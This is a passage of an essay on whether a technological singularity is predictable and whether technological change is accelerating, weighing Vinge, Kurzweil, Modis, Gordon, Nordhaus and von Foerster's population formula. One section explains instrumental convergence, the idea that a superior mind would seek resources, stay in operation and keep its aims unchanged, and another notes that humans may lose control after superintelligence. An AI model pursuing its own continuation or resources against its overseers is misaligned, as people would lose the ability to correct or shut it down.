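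On the second claim, he denied that minds can be ranked so that none can understand those above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people are capable of it. Even very stupid computer programs can work with most ideas if people explain them in enough detail. He added that groups already understand things that no single member does, and that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, argued similarly that a person with enough time and data could follow any reasoning a superior mind could produce.

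In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. A person would need about 2,700 years to retrace one day of its thinking. Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to expect that people could understand such a mind's decisions given enough time, but a forecast has to come before the decision.

In a mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the software developer Hal Finney made a better animal comparison than the goldfish. He pointed out that insects can predict people at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive by living with us. People might likewise predict simple things about superior minds without grasping their thoughts. This is true, but butterflies evolved their caution through natural selection, over countless generations in which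 the incautious died, and it did not prepare them for insecticides or ploughed-up meadows. People facing a new kind of mind would have no such history to learn from, and they care about more than avoiding capture.

Among the other contributors, Gregory Benford expected that if a few people did advance beyond everyone else's understanding, most of humanity would barely notice. David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, though he thought a singularity was likely. Sandberg complained that people kept ending discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as believers end them by invoking the will of God. As a remedy, Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ, making each one an axis of a grid, and working out what happens in the empty cells.

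Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but only on intuition, and he found a calmer picture more plausible than he once had. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions using the results of a vast amount of unconscious work, like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But by the end he complained that Vinge's "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhuman minds.

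### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In a 1998 comment, Yudkowsky went further than Vinge, claiming that evolution, familiar physics and game theory would all stop applying after the singularity. He later wrote one of the best replies to the argument from superior minds, and that reply does not refute the third premise.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* considers what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. The belief does not help the weak player predict moves, because whichever grandmaster is playing, the weak player would guess the move that looks best to a weak player. It does help predict the result, since the weak player should put more probability on positions in which Kasparov has won. If Kasparov loses, that counts against the belief.

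Predicting who will win a chess game can be far easier than predicting the moves. Suppose a spectator guesses each of Kasparov's moves correctly half the time, which is generous. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion, yet the same spectator might reasonably be 80 per cent sure that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky's second example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they had started from another street. To make this prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

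A system doesn't have to be intelligent for people to predict its result without knowing the steps it will take. This kind of prediction works for anything that keeps correcting its course towards a known target and is strong enough to overcome what gets in the way. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, though nobody knows when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and the number of guests. The prediction fails when the night is too cold for the boiler to keep the room at 20°C.

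Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve requires knowing its goal. If Kasparov is letting a child win, his skill makes him more likely to lose. A forecaster who knows that an agent is brilliant but not what it wants can conclude only that the future will suit it, which rules out almost nothing. This difficulty is easy to miss in chess because the rules define the goal and everyone can check whether a player has achieved it. Forecasters could also draw on Kasparov's long public record, which they would not have for a new kind of mind.

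The method also weakens when agents of similar strength want incompatible things. Nobody can predict with much confidence who will win a chess game between two players as strong as Kasparov. Even a correct forecast of the outcome may leave out what matters to a bystander. A pedestrian can know that the car is going to the airport without knowing whether it will come down their street.

### What might stay predictable?

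If people don't know a smarter mind's aims, they can only predict what it will do from facts that hold whatever those aims are. The usual candidates are physical limits, scarcity, competition and the means that are useful for almost any purpose.

The safest predictions are about physical limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the 1998 exchange that a future is predictable to the extent that people can judge some possibilities more likely than others, and that physics already rules out many, such as those with faster-than-light signals. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so people can discover limits on future machines before inventing them. There are also problems that no conventional algorithm can solve efficiently, however clever its designer.

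But a calculated limit can be wrong if it depends on knowing every relevant natural process. In 1890 many physicists believed the Sun could have shone for only tens of millions of years, because they knew of no fuel that would last longer. They had calculated this limit from the conservation of energy, which still holds, but the limit was wrong because they did not know about nuclear fusion. Physics is also more useful for predicting what a superior mind cannot do than what it will choose to do. Bostrom's definition of unpredictability made an exception for physics, so these forecasts do not refute even the strong claim as he stated it.

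Resources would be scarce partly because of physics. If Bostrom's sphere of settlement expands at a constant speed, its volume grows with the cube of time. After 100 years it grows by about 3 per cent a year, and after 1,000 years by about 0.3 per cent. Any civilisation whose needs grow at a steady percentage will eventually need more than it can obtain, so even very powerful minds would have to choose between uses for their resources.

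It is harder to predict what would be scarce, or whether people would have any of it to sell. The philosopher Max More expected a superintelligence to need money and the cooperation of slower humans and companies, and he thought this would limit change to "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge thought it plausible that such minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on anyone else. More's forecast is reasonable for the early years, but it stops applying once the machines can run the mines and factories themselves.

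Economic forecasts can also depend on unstated assumptions about human psychology. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the supply of investment limits growth, and that human impatience limits that supply as long as the economy grows slowly. Minds willing to wait a thousand years for a return would invest differently.

Competition would make some behaviour predictable, because minds that didn't defend or expand their resources would lose ground to those that did. But this requires several competitors, and Bostrom suspected there might be only one superintelligence. Rational competitors can also settle into many different arrangements. Game theory predicts that drivers will all keep to the same side of the road, but not which side. Superior minds might also avoid conflicts that people could not, by merging or by proving to one another that they will keep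 their promises.

Capable minds also do not necessarily compete with everyone. Nielsen observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth because they need different things from it. Superintelligent machines might prefer some niche that people hardly use.

The last candidate is the most useful when a mind's aims are unknown. A mind that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make park benches would both benefit from more energy and materials, from staying in operation and from keeping their aims unchanged. Similarly, a chess spectator who knows nothing of a player's plan can still expect the player to take a free queen. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea in 2008, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence. Bostrom's prediction of expansion into space depends on it.

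A player who is trying to lose will refuse it, though, and some aims would make resources or survival pointless. A mind that wanted only to finish one small task and switch itself off would have little reason to colonise anything. Similarly, people with very different ambitions try to make money, but some take vows of poverty. The argument is therefore a good guide only to minds with large, open-ended aims, and nobody knows in advance whether such minds will exist. Where it applies, it is informative in a way the airport forecast was not. For people who live on resources such a mind could use, the fact that it would seek them may matter more than what it finally wants them for.

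### Prediction and influence

People can influence events they cannot predict. Vinge made this point in 1993, immediately after arguing that nobody could prevent the singularity. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and he said people were free to set the initial conditions so that events unfold in less harmful ways. He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small nudge, and admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

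That admission matters because Bostrom warns that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to steer. But to steer, people only need to predict that one action will probably turn out better than another. Ski patrols deliberately set off avalanches before the slopes open. They can't predict where each block of snow will stop, but they know that fewer people will be underneath it than if it slid later. Similarly, someone who could decide which side Kasparov played for would greatly influence the result without foreseeing any of his moves. People's ability to influence a superior mind and foresee what it will do depends largely on whether they can choose or shape its aims.

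Transpolitica argues that people have to act before a superintelligence emerges, because afterwards humans will probably no longer control what happens. It also argues that people can be uncertain about a superintelligence's intentions and still expect profound change. Vinge's replies were closer to this position than to his strongest claim. He wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhuman minds might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

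## Is technological change accelerating?

The argument for a shrinking prediction horizon depends on technological change speeding up. Ray Kurzweil says that the overall pace of technical progress doubles about every ten years. The evidence for acceleration is strong in computing and over the very long run of human history. But economists who have looked for it in productivity and research since the mid-twentieth century have mostly found a slowdown.

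### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from evolution. An evolutionary process uses the results of one stage to build the next, so later stages tend to come sooner. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that four steps keep its overall growth exponential:

1. Each technology follows an S-curve, levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential.
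2. Before progress stalls, a different technology takes over the same job and begins its own S-curve. Kurzweil calls this a paradigm shift.
3. Engineers use the better tools from one round to design the next, which therefore goes faster.
4. Success attracts money and people, which adds more speed.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in a series that began with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census and continued with relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001, so computing power per dollar grew faster than exponentially through four changes of technology.

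In the small mathematical model that accompanies the chart, computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and the rate at which they gain new knowledge is proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge's growth rate rises over time.

The result depends on strict proportion. Suppose instead that four times the knowledge only doubled the speed at which new knowledge arrived, because the remaining problems were harder. If knowledge took 10 years to double, the next doubling would take about 14 years and the one after that 20. Better tools would still help to make better tools, but growth would be slower than exponential. Establishing the law therefore requires measuring how strong the feedback is, not just showing that it exists.

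For progress to continue, a successor technology also has to exist. Passenger travel sped up for 150 years as trains replaced coaches, aeroplanes replaced trains, and jets replaced propellers. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, looked like the next step, but it retired in 2003 without a replacement, and airliners now fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil writes that his law applies to all technology but can be measured with remarkable precision in information-based technologies, and nearly all his charts cover those.

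### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, it will be 2 times the 2000 level by 2010, 4 times by 2020 and 1,024 times by 2100. Counting each decade at its final pace, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the last 10,240. The ten decades add up to 20,460 years, about half of which come in the 2090s.

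This sum applies each decade's final pace to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. This difference matters little compared with the assumption that the pace doubles every ten years, which Kurzweil attributes to his models.

That assumption is easier to judge when applied to the past. If the pace of progress doubled every decade, half the progress of the twentieth century would have come after 1990 and seven-eighths of it after 1970. The aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power, television, the transistor, the contraceptive pill and the Moon landing would all have to fit into the remaining eighth. The years from 2000 to 2026 would have brought about five times as much change as the whole twentieth century. Yet someone who had slept through those years would recognise the cars, kitchens and airliners, though they would need to learn about smartphones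 and talking computers. A ten-year doubling may describe some aspect of computing, but it looks far too fast for technology in general.

### A straight line from the first cells to the web

Kurzweil's evidence for the overall pace of change is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall roughly on a straight line. The gaps shrink from about 2 billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the web.

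In both cases the wait was about half the time between the event and Kurzweil's 2005 book. Life began some 4 billion years ago, and the personal computer appeared about 29 years before the book. This constant ratio makes the line straight. On such a line, the pace doubles whenever the time left until 2005 halves, not every ten years. It doubles once in the century before 1905, again by 1955, and again by 1980. This pattern is hyperbolic, and the pace becomes infinite at whatever date the chart is made.

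The trend's ending at the present is suspicious, because a biased choice of events can produce the same line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago because recent events come to mind more easily. The gaps between them are 700, 200, 70 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the age of the earlier event, so these points also form a nearly straight line. A historian with the same habit in 1800 would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1800.

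The line is straight partly because the range of gaps that can appear on the chart depends on how long ago the events happened. An event from 29 years ago can't be followed by a century's wait, since the next event on the list has also already happened. Ancient events could have been close together, but geologists usually can't separate two changes in fish that happened a thousand years apart 400 million years ago, so such short gaps almost never show up on the chart.

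In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) asked whether Kurzweil was drawing a trend through arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made the exponential trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device of 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, since anyone can count calculations per dollar, but it doesn't help with milestones, which have no such measure.

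Kurzweil's book defends the milestones differently. It combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they all show the same trend. Using different compilers protects the chart against Kurzweil's personal taste, but not against a bias they all share from looking back from about the same date.

Still, some of the acceleration is real. People made stone hand-axes of much the same design for more than a million years, and archaeologists have found enough of them to know that changes in the design weren't simply forgotten. Farming, writing and steam power then arrived within about 12,000 years. This is strong evidence that technology changes faster now than in the Stone Age, but it doesn't help much in judging whether it changes faster now than in 1950.

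### Modis and Kurzweil read the same data

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected the data behind Kurzweil's milestone charts but came to reject Kurzweil's conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that the data are weak. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. From 302 events, he identified 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet.

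Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore inversely proportional to the wait. By this measure, a milestone followed by a 50-year wait brought twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year wait. The changes rise steeply over the sequence of milestones. An exponential fits them well, but so does the first half of a bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate of an S-curve. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, though Modis called this a weak argument.

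The two curves differed much more in their forecasts than in their fit to the data. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The bell-shaped curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis concluded that change had peaked in the mid-1990s and that people born in the 1940s would see more of it than any earlier or later generation.

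The exponential forecast has failed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update some twenty years after his first article, Modis pointed out that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared. The bell curve has not done well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and his table in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. He has since moved the curve's peak from the 1990s to about the present. He expects the next milestone around 2050, bringing less change than AI but more than nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA together.

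His newer list has 14 milestones, starting with fire. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent gap is the shortest of all. He fitted his curve to the first 13 milestones, and it peaks between the 13th and 14th, so every point he used lies on the rising side and the decline is only extrapolated. To support the decline, he notes that world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, which is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. He says that this doesn't prove causation. He had also used the symmetry of his earlier curve to estimate that the universe would end in roughly 15 billion years, which suggests that the method is unreliable.

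Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth must end somewhere. He generally answers critics who cite S-curves by arguing that new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones, and that matter and energy won't limit computation this century. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves can itself follow a large one. Italy built its railways in three waves, and chemists found the stable elements in four, but both series ended. Modis is right that a series of technologies can run out. But nobody has shown that this one is near its end, as Kurzweil points out, and data from the rising part of a curve can't settle whether it is.

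Modis also raised the objection about memory against his own work. When an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He conceded that fading importance alone might explain the whole pattern, in which case the milestones would support neither man.

### The century after 1870

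Economists measure what people produce and how they live, rather than relying on milestones. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the American economist Robert Gordon argued that daily life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870 a typical American household carried its own water, burned wood or coal, lit its rooms with oil lamps or candles, and travelled no faster than a horse except by train. By 1970 nearly every home had electricity, running water, an indoor toilet, a refrigerator and a telephone, and most families owned a car. Gordon sees rapid progress since then mainly in entertainment, communication and computing.

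Gordon thinks many of the earlier changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, homes went from freezing in winter to a steady temperature all year, and plumbing freed people from carrying water. He once asked whether people would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have everything invented in the following ten years but give up the plumbing. He reported that audiences laughed, because the answer was obvious.

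His figures show the same pattern. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Income per person grew more steadily over the same period, partly because many more women took paid jobs after 1970, so the average American worked more hours. If productivity tracks technology even loosely, progress accelerated in the first half of the twentieth century and then slowed.

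The essayist Freddie deBoer argues similarly in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, responding to a writer who thought the singularity had already happened. She had noted that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D images of her unborn children. DeBoer agrees that such scans are cool but argues that technologists still find it much easier to work with digital information than with physical matter.

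The slowdown can look larger or smaller depending on the unit, as it did with income in dollars and in percentages. In 1915, about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died in their first year. The figure was 20 in 1970 and is now under 6. The first fall saved 80 babies in every thousand and the second about 14, so Gordon's century was far more important to parents. In percentage terms the two falls are similar, at 80 per cent and just over 70. But neither measure shows the acceleration that Kurzweil describes.

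People who believe change is accelerating reply that output statistics miss much of what is new. Statisticians count a free service mostly through the advertising it sells. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans in 2017 how much money they would need to give up search engines for a year, the typical answer was about $17,500. Little of that value appears in national output. Survey answers about large, hypothetical sums are unreliable, but even a tenth of that amount would be a substantial gain.

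But the statistics have always understated the value of new goods. They valued penicillin at what patients paid for it, which was far less than their lives were worth. The American economist William Nordhaus calculated in the 1990s that conventional price indexes had overstated the price of light by roughly a thousandfold since 1800, because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuel and missed the gains in brightness. The error would have to have grown to explain the slowdown after 1970, and grown enormously to hide an acceleration. Free online services may well have increased it, but nobody has found an error nearly that big.

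### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested the feedback loop more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by measuring research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. If raising crop yields by 2 per cent a year once took one team and later takes ten similar teams, research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths.

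Computer chips are the hardest case for sceptics of acceleration because Moore's law held for decades, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year, or by half every ten years. They found that it had also fallen for farm crops, and that it halved about every 13 years for the American economy as a whole. Growth stayed fairly steady because the research effort kept growing.

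As Hanson had argued, better computers did not speed up Moore's law, Kurzweil's best example, because the remaining problems got harder. Companies kept the exponential growth going by hiring more people and spending more money. This is the fourth step in Kurzweil's argument, and it can continue only while more people and money are available.

The measure also depends on the choice to count percentage improvements rather than transistors added. Over two years around 2014, a chip gained about 3 million times as many transistors as it had gained over two years in the early 1970s. The number of researchers was only 18 times as large, so research productivity, counted as transistors added per researcher, rose more than 100,000-fold. The percentage is the better measure here, because Kurzweil's law is about percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues show how much research it took to maintain that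 growth.

Adding researchers can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas for some time. China and India have many talented people who could do research but don't. But if research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, keeping growth constant for another century would take about 200 times today's research effort by the end. World population won't grow nearly that much, so human researchers alone can't keep up. Growth would slow unless something other than people did the research.

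### Computing raced while transport stood still

Technology can advance quickly in one field and not at all in another, as the Australian economist John Quiggin illustrated in a review of Kurzweil's book (*Singularity draft review*, Crooked Timber, 2005; republished in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin, 2026). The American publisher took six weeks to get the book to him, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship. But his great-grandfather could send messages abroad only by telegraph, while Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents.

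He thought people whose lives centre on computers mistake their own experience for everyone's. The average American was spending more time in the car to shop and get to work than a generation earlier, and often travelling more slowly. He also thought nothing from recent decades of biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill. Believers in the singularity tended to dismiss such facts, arguing that slow cars won't matter to people who can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light.

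That answer assumes the breakthroughs that are in dispute. But parts of the review are now out of date. Since 2005, biologists have learned to edit genes cheaply, drug companies have produced vaccines against a new virus within a year, and new drugs have made large weight loss common, so the comparison with penicillin is no longer as one-sided. The point about transport holds up better. Electric cars are cleaner and some cars now drive themselves, but most people's journeys take about as long as they did in 1990.

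Unequal progress also helps to explain the disagreement about acceleration. By one measure, computing has grown more than a trillionfold, while houses, roads and meals have changed modestly. Whether technology as a whole is accelerating depends on how much weight each part of life should have.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists weight each part of the economy by how much people spend on it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) uses these weights to work out when fast progress in computing would speed up the whole economy. He accepts that progress in computing has been phenomenal. The cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But computing cannot replace food, and making almost anything still takes labour, energy and materials.

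In a hypothetical economy, information products account for 10 per cent of spending and improve by 50 per cent a year, while everything else accounts for 90 per cent and improves by 1 per cent. Overall growth is 5.9 per cent a year. If people buy so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises to half, growth climbs above 25 per cent. If they buy only a little more, so that its share shrinks to 1 per cent, growth falls to about 1.5 per cent, even though information products still improve by 50 per cent a year. Economists call the two kinds of goods elastic substitutes in the first case and inelastic substitutes in the second.

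Nordhaus checked which case applies to American consumers, using 89 categories of spending since 1929. In general, the categories whose prices fell fastest took a smaller share of spending over time, which is the inelastic case. Consumers' spending choices therefore won't produce runaway growth. Even if consumers switched heavily to information products, the economy could grow only as fast as its fastest-improving industry.

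Unlimited growth would have to come from production. If computers and robots could easily replace workers and other inputs in making everything, including more computers and robots, growth could keep rising. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not greatly accelerate. For this reason, Nordhaus thinks that if Simon's first prediction comes true, his second will probably be wrong.

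An approaching singularity should leave traces in economic data well before it arrives. Productivity growth should speed up, the prices of machines should fall ever faster, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100 per cent as workers become unnecessary. Futurism reports that the evidence met two of Nordhaus's seven conditions for an approaching singularity. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his paper, productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus saw no singularity before 2100.

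These tests are better than milestones because they set the criteria for a singularity in advance and anyone can repeat them. But their data stop in the mid-2010s, before machines could write software or hold a conversation. The tests were also designed to detect an acceleration that builds up over years in the national accounts. If machines suddenly became able to replace workers, the accounts would show little sign of it beforehand.

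Quiggin returned to this issue in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He observed that information technology's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant for decades because rising use had almost offset falling prices. This puts demand on the borderline between Nordhaus's two cases. Quiggin expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely untouched. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but said no one could tell for sure.

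### Has AI changed the figures?

If productivity growth had doubled every decade from about 2 per cent in 2000, in line with Kurzweil's pace, it would now be about 12 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no acceleration in the growth of American output from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the country recovered from the pandemic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

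Productivity growth has risen somewhat in recent years. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2 per cent a year from 2019 to late 2025. In the second and third quarters of 2025 it grew at annual rates above 4 per cent. Quarterly figures vary widely, and firms can raise output per hour for reasons unrelated to AI, such as laying off their least productive workers. A few years of growth above 3 per cent would still be notable, although American growth was close to that for most of the period from 1947 to 1973.

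Studies of AI at work have found gains on particular tasks and little effect on whole firms. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among novices. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In early 2026, economists published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, more than four-fifths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by about 1.4 per cent over the next three.

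These studies all measured older systems than those in use today, so they are better evidence of how slowly firms adapt to a new tool than of what the tool can do. Electricity is the usual precedent for this delay. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors in place of one large steam engine. The absence of a boom in the statistics is therefore weak evidence that AI won't cause one, though it is good evidence that the acceleration had not reached the wider economy by 2025.

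AI could also affect growth by doing research, which might break the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. They describe a world in which people do the research and their numbers grow slowly. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year after matching the human total, which is more than four and a half doublings a year. If research effort has to double every 13 years to offset ideas getting harder to find, one year of such growth is enough to offset about 60 years of that effect.

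The offset would be smaller in practice. Faster research would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so research productivity would fall more quickly than it has. Research also has weak links of the kind Jones describes, since a thousand times as many analysts can't make a crop mature in a week. Fields that consist almost entirely of thought and computation, such as mathematics and software, have the fewest weak links and should accelerate first.

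## Can growth reach infinity at a finite date?

Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbolic curve approaches infinity at a finite date. In *Science* in November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

When the day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The calculation is still worth working through because researchers who study machines that improve machines now use nearly the same equation.

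### How a population formula blows up

Biologists usually assume that a growing population slows its own growth, because more animals compete for the same food. This produces an S-curve, which fruit flies in milk bottles follow quite well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can talk to one another. Cooperating people resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger team may play better. Von Foerster's group therefore assumed that growth per person rises with the number of people.

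Suppose a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that it grows by 0.5 per cent a year at 1 billion people, 1 per cent at 2 billion and 2 per cent at 4 billion. If N is the population in billions, it grows by 0.005 × N² billion a year. By calculus, 1/N falls at this rate divided by N², which is always 0.005 a year. Starting from 1 billion people, 1/N therefore falls from 1 to zero in 200 years, at which point N is infinite.

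In general, N = K / (t₀ − t), where N is the population, t₀ is the date at which it reaches infinity and K is a constant. The Illinois group also raised the time remaining, t₀ − t, to a power k, to allow population size to have a stronger or weaker effect on growth. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. In the best fit, K was 179 billion, k was 0.99 and t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by 7 per cent.

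Naming a Friday was partly a joke, since the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. So was the remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The three were more serious about how steady the trend had been. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

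The fit is less impressive than it sounds. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while later estimates run from about 170 million to 400 million. Nobody knows the population of the Roman era to within 7 per cent, so a curve that passes that close to the estimates may be far from the true figures. The formula also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. But the overall pattern, in which larger populations grew faster, holds under any reasonable revision of the numbers.

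### Population leaves the curve

Under the formula, the population always doubles in about half the time left before the final date, so the doubling time falls from 34 years in 1960 to three and a half in 2020.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Doubling time under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 26 years |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 19 years |
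| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14 years |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.5 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.5 years |

The growth rate of world population peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas under the formula it should have kept rising. Even so, for about thirty years the population was larger than the formula predicted, and in 1990 the total alone still made doomsday look slightly ahead of schedule. A total can stay close to a hyperbola for decades after the process behind it has changed, so the growth rate is the better indicator.

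People could not have reproduced fast enough to keep matching the formula in any case. By 2007 the population would have had to double every ten years. With 30 years between generations, that means an eightfold increase per generation, or about sixteen surviving children for every woman.

The trend broke because parents chose to have fewer children. They did so as people grew richer, more of their children survived, more women went to school and took paid work, and contraception improved. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Women worldwide had about five children each in 1960 and have a little over two today. Von Foerster's group had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce families to just above two children. Family size has fallen most of the way to that level without one, although some governments, above all China's, used coercion.

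The blogger Scott Alexander argues that these choices also prevented an economic singularity. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking along with the population's for thousands of years, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. In his account, population growth drove the acceleration. More people had more ideas, better ideas made it possible to feed more people, and the larger population had ideas even faster. This feedback loop broke when people who grew richer stopped having more children. Money could still buy tractors to replace farm workers' physical labor, but tractors couldn't replace people as a source of ideas.

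This explains why an accelerating trend stopped without any shortage of food or energy. The evidence for the date is mixed, though. Population growth did begin to slow in the 1960s, but in Britain the accelerating pattern had already faded by about 1900, and American income per person had grown at a steady 2 per cent since 1870. The economic part of the explanation also relies on figures for ancient output that are largely guesswork.

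### Ideas, eras and random shocks

The economist Michael Kremer had worked out the mechanism in 1993, in a study of population from one million BC to 1990. Following Thomas Malthus, he assumed that for most of history extra food led to more people, so population rose with technology. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of technology. Because population grows at the same pace as technology, its growth rate is proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation.

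Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and farming, then Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The order matches this prediction, but there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

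The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that most population and output figures from before 1500 are rough reconstructions, and that they fit a few sudden jumps about as well as one smooth hyperbola.

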